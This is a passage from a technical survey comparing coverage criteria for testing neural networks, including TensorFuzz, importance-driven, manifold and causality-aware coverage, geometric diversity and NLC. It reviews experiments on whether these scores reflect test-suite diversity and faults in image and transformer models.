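Some criteria measure spread by counting inputs that lie far apart, combinations of states in a few neurons, causal links between neurons, or cells in a compressed map of the input space. Another measure calculates a volume. These methods don't require a covariance matrix or the division of every neuron's range into cells. They differ in what the tester records for each input, how the score summarizes those records, and which settings someone has to choose. Each can also be checked for monotonicity, order independence and a known maximum, the three properties that Kim and colleagues require.

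Cluster coverage, importance-driven coverage and causality-aware coverage use the tested network's activations, as NLC does. Manifold coverage, input distribution coverage and geometric diversity instead use a separate network to describe the inputs, so a test suite gets the same score whichever model it tests.

### Distance from earlier inputs

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted coverage-guided fuzzing from ordinary software to neural networks. They considered NC too easy to satisfy, because other researchers had brought a digit classifier close to 100% with 25 random images. They wanted a score that is hard to exhaust but still rewards small steps, and that works on any architecture. Their tool repeats the following loop:

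1. It picks an input from a collection called the corpus, favouring recent additions.
2. It alters the input at random. An image gets some noise, and a text loses, gains or changes one character.
3. It runs the altered input through the network and records an activation vector, often only from the last layer or the one before it.
4. It looks up the nearest activation vector already in the corpus. If the distance is greater than a chosen limit L, the altered input joins the corpus.
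5. It checks separately whether the network's output shows the kind of error that the tester is looking for.

The corpus therefore grows by one whenever an input starts a new cluster. With L = 2, the square suite from the earlier example has four clusters and the line suite has two, whatever the order of the inputs, whereas NLC ranks the line suite higher. The distance rule also handles gaps better. In the suite with clusters around (4, 4) and (8, 8), an input at (6, 6) lowers NLC, but TensorFuzz keeps it if no earlier vector lies within L of it.

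The cluster count depends on L, however. With L = 1, the line and square suites both have four clusters. With L = 3, the line suite has one or two, depending on which input comes first, a problem the count shares with increase-only NLC. The count also has no known maximum. Rescaling a hidden layer changes all the distances in it, so the same L can be strict for one network and lenient for another that behaves identically.

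Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on three kinds of error. For one of them, they deliberately built a numerical flaw into a digit classifier so that a rare input could produce a "not a number" value. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no MNIST image triggered the flaw. TensorFuzz found an image that triggered it in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

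The next experiment compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy cut to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz, limited to small changes in each pixel, still found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from, while random search with the same number of alterations found none. The last experiment used a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. Both methods got it to repeat words, but in 24 hours TensorFuzz got it to produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search.

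These experiments include a baseline without coverage, unlike Yan and colleagues' comparison of DeepHunter with PGD. But TensorFuzz also builds new alterations on top of earlier ones, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the distance rule. A fuzzer that kept altered inputs at random would be a better control. The results also concern the search for errors, so they don't establish that a finished suite with more clusters is better.

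### Combinations of important neurons

*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* takes a different route to the joint distribution. Its tool, DeepImportance, ignores most of a layer and examines a few neurons closely. To choose them it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's decisions. The method starts with the network's output value for an input and passes it backwards, layer by layer, so that each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

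Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, aⱼ is its activation, wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and weights of 1 and 3 to the same neuron. Each contributes 3 to the sum, so each receives half of the relevance, although one is three times as active as the other.

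DeepImportance adds up each neuron's relevance over the training data and keeps the top m neurons of one layer. It then clusters the training activations of each of these neurons, choosing the number of clusters that separates the values best, which was between two and four in the experiments. A test input covers the combination of clusters whose centres are nearest to its activations. Importance-driven coverage is the share of all possible combinations that the test suite covers.

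In the running example, suppose both neurons are important and each has a low cluster centred on 1 and a high cluster centred on 3. The line suite covers two of the four combinations, low-low and high-high, for a coverage of 50%. The square suite covers all four. Four inputs are enough to fill four cells, so this coarser division separates the suites, which the grid of 16 cells could not do.

The number of combinations limits how many neurons the method can handle. With only two clusters each, the 84 neurons in the second-to-last layer of LeNet-5 would have about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations. The experiments therefore used 6 to 12 neurons. Six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. The tester has to choose the layer as well as m, which the paper calls the only hyperparameter.

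Once the clusters are fixed, adding tests never lowers the score, and the order of the tests does not affect it. The maximum is 100%, but it may be unreachable, since two neurons that always rise together never produce a low-high combination. Importance-driven coverage also avoids NLC's problem with rescaling, because rescaling a neuron leaves its relevance unchanged and stretches its clusters by the same factor.

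The evidence for the method is weak. To test whether coverage reflects diversity, the paper added noise to test images, either in the 2% of pixels that mattered most to the network's answer, which it called "semantically diverse", or in the same number of random pixels. Adding the first set to the original images always gave higher coverage than adding the second, but the difference was small. For LeNet-4, the scores were 65.8% and 64.2% with m = 6, and 18.1% and 16.9% with m = 10. Noise in important pixels is also a narrow kind of diversity, and the paper used the same explanation technique to choose both the pixels and the neurons.

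That overlap also affects another of the paper's experiments. After changes to the most relevant pixels, the activations of the selected neurons in LeNet-5 changed by an average distance of 4.18, compared with 0.93 for randomly chosen neurons. Relevance tends to be higher for neurons with high activations, which can change more, so part of the gap is expected. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to test importance-driven coverage independently in their comparison with natural faults, but the code failed on their networks, and contacting its developers did not resolve the errors.

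### Causal links between neurons

Covariance shows that two neurons vary together but not whether one influences the other. Influence usually runs from one layer to the next, and NLC does not compare layers.

In 2023, Zhenlan Ji, Pingchuan Ma, Yuanyuan Yuan and Shuai Wang proposed a causality-aware coverage criterion (CC) to capture this influence. Yuan and Wang had also worked on NLC. CC counts the causal links between neurons that a test suite's activations reveal.

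The line and square suites show why a suite might fail to reveal a causal link. The line suite holds the next layer's n₁ − n₂ neuron at zero, so the activations do not show that n₁ affects it. The square suite varies that neuron's output, which makes the influence visible. The network's weights show which neurons feed which, but not whether the tests exercise those connections.

Inferring links from data requires a setting for how much evidence is enough. There are also many candidate links, since two successive layers with 2,048 neurons each have about 4.2 million pairs. Whether the count of links is monotone depends on how the program updates it. If the program infers the links again from the whole suite each time, the order of the tests does not matter, but a link inferred from a hundred inputs may disappear after a thousand. If the program keeps every link it finds, the count cannot fall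 during a run, but it may depend on how the tester batches the inputs. Testers face the same choice between NLC and its increase-only version.

In 2026, Ren and colleagues still treated the distribution-based and causality-based criteria as the state of the art and included both in their study of language models.

### Cells in a latent space

One reason to leave the tested network out of the calculation is that developers change a model's architecture, training data and settings many times, sometimes several times a day. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that each change can invalidate earlier coverage figures, even if the new model is no better or worse than the old one. They also object to the computing resources needed to record activations, though this objection applies less to NLC. They note that the DeepGauge experiments needed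 a cluster of machines with 196 gigabytes of memory each.

Testers of ordinary software have long combined white-box criteria, which depend on the program's internals, with black-box criteria, which depend on its specification or its range of inputs. An image classifier has no specification listing the kinds of picture it should handle, and dividing the range of every pixel into cells is infeasible. Byun and colleagues therefore learn a small set of features from the training images. Their criterion, manifold combination coverage (MCC), is based on the hypothesis that realistic images occupy a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images.

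To find it, they train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, in which an encoder compresses an image to d numbers and a decoder turns those numbers back into a similar image. The space of these d numbers is called the latent space. The method then divides each of the d dimensions into k ranges, placing the boundaries so that every range holds the same share of the training images. That gives kᵈ cells, and

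MCC = (cells that the suite reaches) / kᵈ

Adding tests never lowers this score, the order of the tests does not affect it, and its maximum is 1. Unlike NLC, it also gives testers a list of what is missing. In a demonstration with two dimensions and ten ranges in each, 45 digit images reached 34 of the 100 cells. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out the digits 2 and 6. When they decoded points from the empty cells, some produced 2s and 6s, and another produced a 0 in a style that the suite lacked.

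The drawback is that the tester must choose d, k and the autoencoder. In the main experiments d was 7 and k was 5 or 6, which gave 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so a suite of 10,000 tests could reach at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them. The autoencoders had between 13 and 38 million parameters, while every model under test had fewer than one million. An encoder also assigns a position to any image, even pure static, so the tester needs a separate check that the inputs are realistic.

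Byun and colleagues compared MCC with other criteria on nine networks, three each for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and steering. They went through a large pool of tests in random order, kept each test that raised the coverage score, and stopped at 10,000. They then calculated each suite's failure score, the share of its tests that reveal a failure. Here are the results for the smallest network on each task, alongside those of a method that ignores coverage and selects the inputs the network is least certain about.

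| Task (LeNet) | Random selection | MCC, k = 5 | MCC, k = 6 | Least certain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.110 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.410 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.245 |
| Steering | 0.160 | 0.345 | 0.467 | 0.656 |

MCC did much better than random selection on steering, about the same on photographs and worse on digits. The steering images came from different driving conditions than the training data, which favors a criterion that rewards unfamiliar regions. Selecting uncertain inputs beat MCC on all nine networks, but that method doesn't measure coverage and works only if the tester has more inputs than the budget allows.

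The same study measured how closely a suite's mix of labels matched that of the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For steering, random selection scored about 0.64 and MCC scored between 0.76 and 0.81. For digits and photographs, random selection scored at least 0.976, and MCC did not generally improve on it. Retraining on suites chosen with MCC worked slightly worse on average than retraining on those chosen with the white-box criteria.

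Input distribution coverage, from Dola and colleagues, follows the same idea by counting combinations of features in the latent space of a generative model. (It shares the abbreviation IDC with importance-driven coverage.) The number of combinations depends heavily on how many features the tester combines. Seven features with five ranges each give 78,125 combinations of all seven, but only 4,375 combinations of three features and 525 of two. Combinatorial testing of ordinary software often uses such small groups because most faults are thought to need only a few conditions to coincide. A test suite can then realistically approach full coverage, though it may miss a failure that requires four features together.

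These criteria do not depend on the model, so a coverage figure stays valid after retraining, and a team can build one suite for a whole series of models. This independence is also their main weakness, because the figure is the same for a good model and a broken one and so cannot guide testers towards a particular model's weaknesses.

### The volume that image features span

Geometric diversity also ignores the tested network, but uses a volume instead of cells. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compute it from each image's VGG-16 features, taken from a late layer and rescaled to between 0 and 1. If V is the table with one row for each of n images and one column for each of m features, then

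geometric diversity = det(V·Vᵀ)

The product V·Vᵀ is the Gram matrix. It has one row and one column per image, and each entry is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, which measures their similarity. The matrix's determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the images' feature vectors.

Suppose two images have the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The edges of the box are at right angles, and the determinant is 1. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the box is flatter and the determinant falls to 0.36. If the images are identical, the box has no volume and the determinant is 0. One duplicate therefore gives an entire suite a score of zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first.

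A more awkward limit is that a suite cannot have more images than the layer has features. A set of n vectors can fill an n-dimensional volume only if there are at least n features, so a layer with 512 features cannot be used to score a suite of 513 images. The determinant of NLC's covariance matrix has the opposite limit, since it needs more inputs than neurons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend the deepest layer of the feature extractor that has enough independent features, so the choice of layer depends on the size of the suite.

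Geometric diversity doesn't depend on the order of the images, but it isn't monotone, so adding an image can lower the score. For fixed feature vectors, adding an image multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from its vector to the span of the others. If that distance is 0.5, the score falls to a quarter of its previous value, even though the suite now contains something new. The measure is suited to comparing suites of equal size, which is how Aghababaeyan and colleagues used it.

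They first checked that geometric diversity rises with the number of classes in a set, which they used as their measure of diversity. They drew 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then replaced some of the images with others from more classes, adding one class at a time, up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A measure based on standard deviations also tended to rise but occasionally dipped. A third measure, based on how much a file-compression program could shrink the set, barely changed and took about an hour per set to compute.

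The standard-deviation measure is closely related to the covariance scores because it equals the square root of the trace of the features' covariance matrix. Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that it can rate two widely separated groups of similar images above a set in which every image is different. In the comparison with natural faults, it had a significant positive correlation in 10 of 30 configurations, while geometric diversity had one in all 30. These results give some experimental support to Kim and colleagues' preference for the determinant over the trace, although they come from image features and not from the layers of a tested network.

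The correlations between geometric diversity and faults are consistent but modest. They lie between 0.25 and 0.39 for four of the six combinations of network and dataset (both MNIST networks, the Fashion-MNIST network and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network), so differences in geometric diversity account for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in how suites rank on faults. A tester choosing between two random suites of the same size would do better to take the more diverse one, but it would often be the wrong choice.

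The correlation might also be partly an artefact. VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for grouping errors into faults, so a suite that is widely spread in that feature space might reach more groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested a version of this by clustering all of the test images, not just the misclassified ones, and checking whether suites that reached more of these clusters also contained more faults. They found no significant positive correlation on the two networks they examined, which makes the simplest form of the artefact less likely. Grouping the errors with features from a different network would be a stronger test.

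Geometric diversity was three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage. It also measures something that the older white-box criteria largely do not capture, since only 13 of its 175 correlations with them were positive and significant. All of these results are for images. Using it on text or sound would require another feature extractor, whose features might track faults less well.

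### How the measures compare with NLC

Importance-driven, manifold and input distribution coverage all have Kim and colleagues' three properties, and each counts cells that the tester fixes in advance. They still require the tester to choose settings, which NLC's formula was meant to make unnecessary.

| Criterion | Recorded for each input | How the score measures spread | Settings | Never falls when testers add tests | Same in any order | Known maximum |
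|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NLC | Activation vector of every layer | Mean absolute covariance, summed over layers | None in the formula | No | Yes | None |
| Cluster coverage (TensorFuzz) | Activation vector, often of one late layer | Number of inputs further than L from earlier ones | L, layer | Only within a single run | No | None |
| Importance-driven coverage | Activations of a few relevant neurons | Share of cluster combinations reached | Number of neurons, layer | Yes | Yes | 100% |
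| Causality-aware coverage | Activations of the network's neurons | Number of causal links revealed | Evidence needed for a link | Depends on the update rule | Depends on the update rule | At most all possible links |
| Manifold coverage | Position in an autoencoder's latent space | Share of cells reached | Autoencoder, d, k | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Input distribution coverage | Position in a generative model's latent space | Feature combinations reached | Generative model, ranges, group size | Yes | Yes | 100% |
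| Geometric diversity | Image features from a separate network | Squared volume that the features span | Feature extractor, layer | No | Yes | None of practical use |

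## Does the score rise with the diversity of the inputs?

A coverage score with awkward mathematics could still be useful if it reliably ranked varied test suites above repetitive ones. To check this, researchers need suites whose order of diversity they already know. Yuan and colleagues, and later Ren and colleagues, made such suites by padding a few real inputs with slightly altered copies, so diversity in these experiments mostly means the number of different originals in a suite.

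### Real images against noisy copies

Yuan and colleagues picked 100 images at random from a test set and made many copies, each with a little white noise added. One suite of copies was as large as the real test set, and another was ten times as large. They expected a good criterion to score the real test set highest, the tenfold suite next and the equal-sized suite lowest. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of text network, on film reviews. Adding noise to words makes no sense, so they shuffled the words of 100 texts instead.

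The scores are increases over the training data. The team reasoned that developers have in effect already tested a network on its training data, so they recorded what each suite added to that baseline. These are the increases in NLC:

| Network and data | Real test set | Copies, ten times as many | Copies, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 403.95 | 0.004 | 0 |
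| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 6,006.38 | 113.37 | 11.00 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 20,327.50 | 413.50 | 49.50 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 10,693.50 | 757.25 | 86.25 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |

NLC gave the expected order in all seven cases. The older criteria mostly put the tenfold suite first. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, top-k neuron patterns with k = 10 rose by the number of images in each suite: 10,000 for the real images, 100,000 for the tenfold suite and 10,000 for the equal-sized one. There were a few exceptions, such as cluster coverage, which ranked the ImageNet suites as expected on VGG-16 at all three distance limits tested.

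The older criteria can also be wrong when the test suites are the same size. On the same ResNet-50, KMNC with k = 100 rose by 8.5 percentage points for the real images and by 27.0 for an equal-sized set of noisy copies. The noise apparently pushed neurons into sections of their range that the training images had missed, while the real test images mostly stayed in sections already covered. The surprise criteria also often rose more for the copies, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria respond to how much a suite differs from the training data, not to its diversity.

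But NLC also rises with the size of the suite when the originals stay the same. In five of the seven cases, making ten times as many copies multiplied the increase in NLC by 8 to 12. This is probably because NLC pools the copies with the stored training statistics, so ten times as many copies carry up to ten times the weight. This counts as a success under the expected order, although it's far from obvious that adding another 90,000 noisy versions of the same 100 pictures makes a suite much more diverse.

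The size of the gaps is hard to interpret too. On CIFAR-10, the real images raised NLC about twice as much as the tenfold copies did for ResNet-50, and about 100,000 times as much for VGG-16. A few images with extreme activations could produce a gap as large as VGG-16's, since variance squares each distance from the mean and a random draw of 100 images would probably miss them.

### Fewer inputs or fewer classes

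The experiment on BigGAN, an image generator, better separates the size of the input set from its diversity. BigGAN makes a picture from a class label and a set of random numbers. Yuan and colleagues started with 32,000 inputs spread evenly over the classes, then kept either some of the inputs in every class or all the inputs in some of the classes. They expected removing classes to reduce diversity more than removing inputs from every class. A generator has no fixed set of training inputs, so NLC started without any training data here.

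| Suite | Inputs | NLC, CIFAR-10 version | NLC, ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32,000 | 1,051.63 | 3,596.89 |
| Half of the inputs in each class | 16,000 | 776.29 | 3,306.88 |
| A tenth of the inputs in each class | 3,200 | 653.62 | 3,141.02 |
| Half of the classes | 16,000 | 280.67 | 2,636.64 |
| A tenth of the classes | 3,200 | 178.92 | 1,462.11 |

The NLC score was higher for 3,200 inputs from all the classes than for 16,000 inputs from half of them. Most of the older criteria had higher scores for the larger suite. For the CIFAR-10 version, for instance, the TKNC score with k = 10 was 48.3% for the smaller suite and 58.5% for the larger one.

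The older criteria also responded to missing classes. With 3,200 inputs, TKNC fell from 48.3% to 45.1% when the inputs came from one class instead of ten. NLC fell much further, from 654 to 179. This is the best evidence for NLC, because the two suites are the same size and differ in what most people would call diversity.

Suite size still had some effect on NLC. A random half of the inputs from the same classes should have nearly the same covariance matrix as the full suite, yet the score of the CIFAR-10 version fell by 26%. The increase-only update is probably the reason, since a larger suite has more inputs that could raise the score.

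### Whose idea of diversity?

Kim and colleagues object that the expected order depends on a single definition of diversity. A tester could measure the distance between two images from their pixels, their positions in a latent space, or the activations they produce, and these measures can give different results. Two images that look the same to a person can produce very different activations, so a suite of noisy copies might be quite diverse when measured by activations. They also argue that diversity differs from coverage, since a suite of assorted corner cases can be highly diverse and still leave most ordinary cases untested.

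They support the objection with two counterexamples on CIFAR-10. One measures diversity with histograms of activations, known as spectra. To make a spectrum, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, normalise a layer's activations, sort them into a fixed number of bins, and record the share in each bin. The histogram is designed not to record which neuron produced which value, because individual neurons differ a great deal between training runs of the same network, while the overall distribution is more stable.

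Kim and colleagues averaged the histograms over each suite and compared the result with the full test set's average using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms and increases the more they differ. They repeated the comparison on 20 retrained networks.

| Suite compared with the full test set | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 100 real images, one from each of 100 clusters | 0.0000218 |
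| Noisy copies of those 100 images | 0.0000795 |
| Noisy copies of 100 random images | 0.0000587 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Copies of carefully chosen images stayed close to the full test set, while copies of images from one cluster were more than 140 times as far from it. Random images did as well as the carefully chosen ones, which matters because Yuan and colleagues had drawn theirs at random.

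The other counterexample is a method that compresses the images into a latent space, groups them into clusters and counts the clusters a suite reaches. It produced 40 clusters for the CIFAR-10 test set, so 40 images, one from each cluster, score as well as all 10,000.

Both results are limited evidence about diversity, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares one set with another and doesn't measure the differences within a set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues excluded it from their own study of diversity for that reason. A suite with a low divergence has a typical mix of activation values, but its inputs may still be similar to one another.

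Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a suite of two inputs produces the activation vectors (0, 4) and (4, 0). Half of the activations are 0 and half are 4. A suite that runs the first input twice has the same histogram, so the divergence between the two suites is zero, although the second contains only one distinct input. The line and square suites also have identical histograms. A suite much more varied than the test set would have a high divergence, and so would look worse.

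The result with the 40 images mainly shows that the clustering measure is coarse. The measure reaches its maximum with 40 well-chosen inputs, so adding the other 9,960 cannot raise the score, much as NC cannot rise once every neuron has been active. The 40 images are real ones rather than noisy copies.

More importantly, neither counterexample ranks the copies above the real test set. At most, the measures fail to distinguish them. Kim and colleagues report no NLC scores for these suites, so the experiment doesn't show whether NLC would have ranked them sensibly. The real test set still belongs at the top, because 10,000 different photographs are, in the ordinary sense, more varied than noisy copies of 100. But Kim and colleagues are right that nobody should call a suite diverse without naming the measure, and this objection is stronger against the assumed order of the two suites of copies,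 which isn't based on any measure.

As an alternative, they suggest building a sequence of test suites, each containing the one before, and recording how strongly a criterion responds at each step. This avoids having to define diversity, but it only works for criteria that never fall when tests are added, which rules out plain NLC. Another weakness is that a criterion that merely counted inputs would pass.

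### Testing transformer language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks, but Ren and colleagues studied transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention module updates every token using information from the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

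The study lists six models, dating from 2018 to 2023, with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoders, which turn a text into an internal representation. GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoders, which write text one token at a time, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. The diversity results cover BERT, T5 and Llama-2.

Four of the six tasks involve classification: sorting news by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two are translation and summarisation. The researchers fine-tuned the models with five random seeds and averaged the results.

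Of the numbers inside each block, they treated four sets as neurons:

- the outputs of all the attention heads (parallel attention calculations), joined end to end
- the result of the projection that mixes those outputs
- the intermediate activations of the feed-forward network
- the feed-forward network's final output

They left out the queries, keys and values, which are intermediate quantities that attention uses to work out how much each token should draw on the others. They would like to include these quantities in future work, since the quantities may carry more information about errors.

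Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a text's tokens because this takes little compute and gives a stable summary. But averaging discards the spread within a text, so the score doesn't reflect it. For example, a text whose two tokens have the activation vectors (0, 4) and (4, 0) has an average of (2, 2), the same as a text in which both tokens produce (2, 2). Long texts may also have more similar averages, in which case a suite of long texts would have a lower NLC than an equally varied suite of short ones.

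The team computed NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage and both versions of NLC. For causality-aware coverage, they used only three layers per model, and the score was the share of connections between neurons that a statistical test could recover from the suite's activations.

### The diversity test on texts

The design follows that of Yuan and colleagues. The original suite has 5,000 texts. For the comparison suites, Ren and colleagues drew a small random subset and slightly changed its characters or words until they had 5,000 texts or a larger multiple of that number. They give the subset's size both as 10% of the originals (500 texts) and as 100 texts. The originals are again expected to score highest, followed by the larger altered suite and then the smaller one.

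| Criterion | Expected order, classification | Expected order, generation |
|---|---|---|
| NC (three thresholds) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| KMNC (three values of k) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| NBC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| SNAC | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Plain NLC | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Increase-only version (NLC+) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 26 of 33 | 18 of 22 |

The totals add up to 44 of 55, although the study's summary gives 44 of 56. One of the 44 is doubtful. The study marks NLC+ as correct for T5 on classification, but the printed score of the originals (0.479) is slightly below that of the larger altered suite (0.481). By the printed scores, NLC+ succeeded in only 1 of 3 classification cases, and the total is 43 of 55.

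So the criterion that had beaten all the others on images came last on texts, and two of the neuron counts it was meant to replace got everything right. The scores themselves are kinder to NLC than this tally:

| Model and type of task | Plain NLC: originals | Larger altered suite | Smaller altered suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, classification | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| BERT, classification | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
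| T5, classification | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| Llama-2, generation | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| T5, generation | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Plain NLC scored the originals highest every time, at about 1.5 to 2.4 times the score of either altered suite. In all four of its failures, it put the two altered suites in the wrong order. If both come from the same originals, they should have nearly the same covariance matrix, so a score that measures spread need not be higher for the larger suite. A count tends to rise with every additional input. NBC and SNAC may therefore order the altered suites correctly because one is larger, and Yuan and colleagues had criticized these criteria for depending on suite size.

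The increase-only version did worse on the easier comparison. On T5, it scored the originals slightly below the larger altered suite for both types of task. NC saturated at low thresholds. With t = 0.25, all three suites scored 100% on BERT.

Ren and colleagues also controlled for suite size. They built suites of a fixed size from increasingly large subsets of the originals, and coverage generally rose with the number of originals. They show this for one configuration in classification and one in generation.

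### Balanced classes

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues measured diversity by the number of classes. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. They expected the scores to rise in that order, and the scores did so in 30 of 33 cases. Two of the exceptions were for NC, because its score was already close to 100%. The third was for NLC+, which the team attributed to that criterion's dependence on the order of the inputs.

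For all three models, plain NLC correctly rose more with the diversity of the texts than with their number. Doubling the number of texts from the same class raised it by 2% to 14%. Replacing half of those texts with texts from a second class raised it by 64% to 72%, while NBC rose by 18% to 40%. This is expected from the formula, because a model trained to tell two classes apart tends to give them different average activations. The distance between those averages adds to the variances and covariances, as it did for the clusters around (4, 4) and (8, 8).

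The experiment doesn't show that NLC keeps rising as more classes are added. The two-class suites have the same plain NLC, to three decimal places, as the original suites in the diversity test, even though two of the four classification tasks have more than two classes.

It's also unclear who would need the score for this purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help to choose a balanced set of texts for people to label. But their suites contained only texts that the model had classified correctly, so they could have measured the balance exactly by counting the model's predictions, without a covariance matrix. Coverage would be more useful where predictions are unreliable, which the experiment didn't test.

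### Why the results may have reversed

No experiment has established why the neuron counts failed on images and succeeded on texts, so what follows is conjecture. The difference may come from the baseline. Yuan and colleagues measured how many cells each suite covered beyond those the training data had already covered. Real test images resemble training images and add few new cells, while noise adds many. Ren and colleagues report each suite's total score, counted from zero. That total includes ordinary behaviour, and a varied suite covers more of it than a suite of altered copies does.

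NBC and SNAC need training data to set their bounds in either case, but the amount may have differed. On classification tasks, the original texts had an NBC of 45% to 50%, whereas real test inputs never added more than 0.27% in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. If two random samples of equal size come from the same source, each has an even chance of containing a neuron's highest activation. Scores near 50% are therefore about what we would expect if the bounds came from about 5,000 texts rather than full training sets of 25,000 to 550,000. With a baseline that small, NBC would in effect estimate how many independent inputs a suite contains, so copies of a few texts would score low.

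The baseline is a weaker explanation for NLC's results, because NLC also started from nothing on BigGAN and gave the expected order there. The version of the formula probably matters more, since Yuan and colleagues used the increase-only update, which, unlike plain NLC, tends to favour larger suites. Averaging over tokens may have removed some of the spread that NLC is supposed to measure. Changing a few letters or words is also a different kind of alteration from white noise. Chance could account for part of the pattern too, since there were only five cases for each version of NLC and some were decided by a difference of 0.001 or 0.002. Running both versions on the same suites, with and without the training baseline, would separate several of these explanations.

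All of these suites differ from one another far more than the ones a tester would normally choose between. A criterion that distinguishes 5,000 real texts from altered copies of a few hundred has detected gross redundancy, which a tester could also find by searching for near-duplicates. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random suites of natural images, which differ much less, the older criteria showed almost no relation to geometric diversity. That study predates NLC, and neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested NLC on suites that similar.

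## Does the score rise with faults, and does it help to find them?

Testers value diversity mainly because a varied suite should find more faults than a repetitive one. Whether NLC rises with the number of faults is a separate question from whether it rises with diversity, and the answer depends on what counts as a fault.

### Natural errors, adversarial examples and faulty models

A natural error is a misclassified input that nobody crafted by hand, which excludes adversarial examples. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through a network, uses the term this way. A fault in the model itself is a developer's mistake, such as a bug in the training code or a badly chosen training setting. Kim and colleagues note that developers use "fault" in this wider sense, while most research on coverage has used adversarial examples.

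The two kinds of input need separate treatment because, as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) points out, some adversarial inputs fail to fool the network and some natural inputs reveal errors. The study therefore set out to correlate coverage with each kind separately, using test sets of a controlled size.

Many coverage scores rise whenever a test suite grows, so suite size matters when testing whether a score rises with faults. Guo and colleagues' survey lists nine studies that added error-revealing inputs to a suite and measured the change in coverage, but only five that kept the suite's size fixed and varied the number of errors in it.

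### Adversarial images against the test set

Yuan and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with PGD and CW, which succeeded more than 98% of the time on all three networks. They reasoned that a suite full of errors should score higher than the ordinary test set. These are the increases in NLC over the training data:

| Network | Test images | CW, from training images | PGD, from training images | PGD, from test images |
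|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 8.6 |
| VGG-16 | 403.9 | 931.0 | 4,749.1 | 1,584.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 10.4 |

NLC gave the expected order every time, and NBC, SNAC and distance-based surprise coverage (DSC) also gave it. NC, TKNC, top-k patterns and cluster coverage instead rose more for the test images, and KMNC barely responded to the attacks.

The team attacked training images because an altered photograph of a cat still shows the same cat. Any increase should come from the attack and not from new content. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so if the team attacked all the training images, as its success figures imply, the adversarial suites were about five times as large as the test set.

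The earlier experiment with noisy copies showed that the increase in NLC can be almost proportional to the number of images. The CW suites scored only 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as the test set, so their size alone might explain the difference. The PGD result is more convincing because when the team attacked the test images instead, NLC was still about 4 to 17 times as high as for the unaltered images. There is no such comparison for CW.

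### Perturbed images that keep their answers

PGD images could score high because they cause errors or simply because their pixels were altered. To tell which, Yuan and colleagues picked 1,000 test images at random and added PGD or CW perturbations that did not change the network's answers. They expected these images to score above zero, because they were varied, but below the full test set, which had ten times as many images and did contain errors.

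| Network | 10,000 test images | 1,000 with PGD perturbations | 1,000 with CW perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16 | 403.95 | 48.35 | 36.21 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

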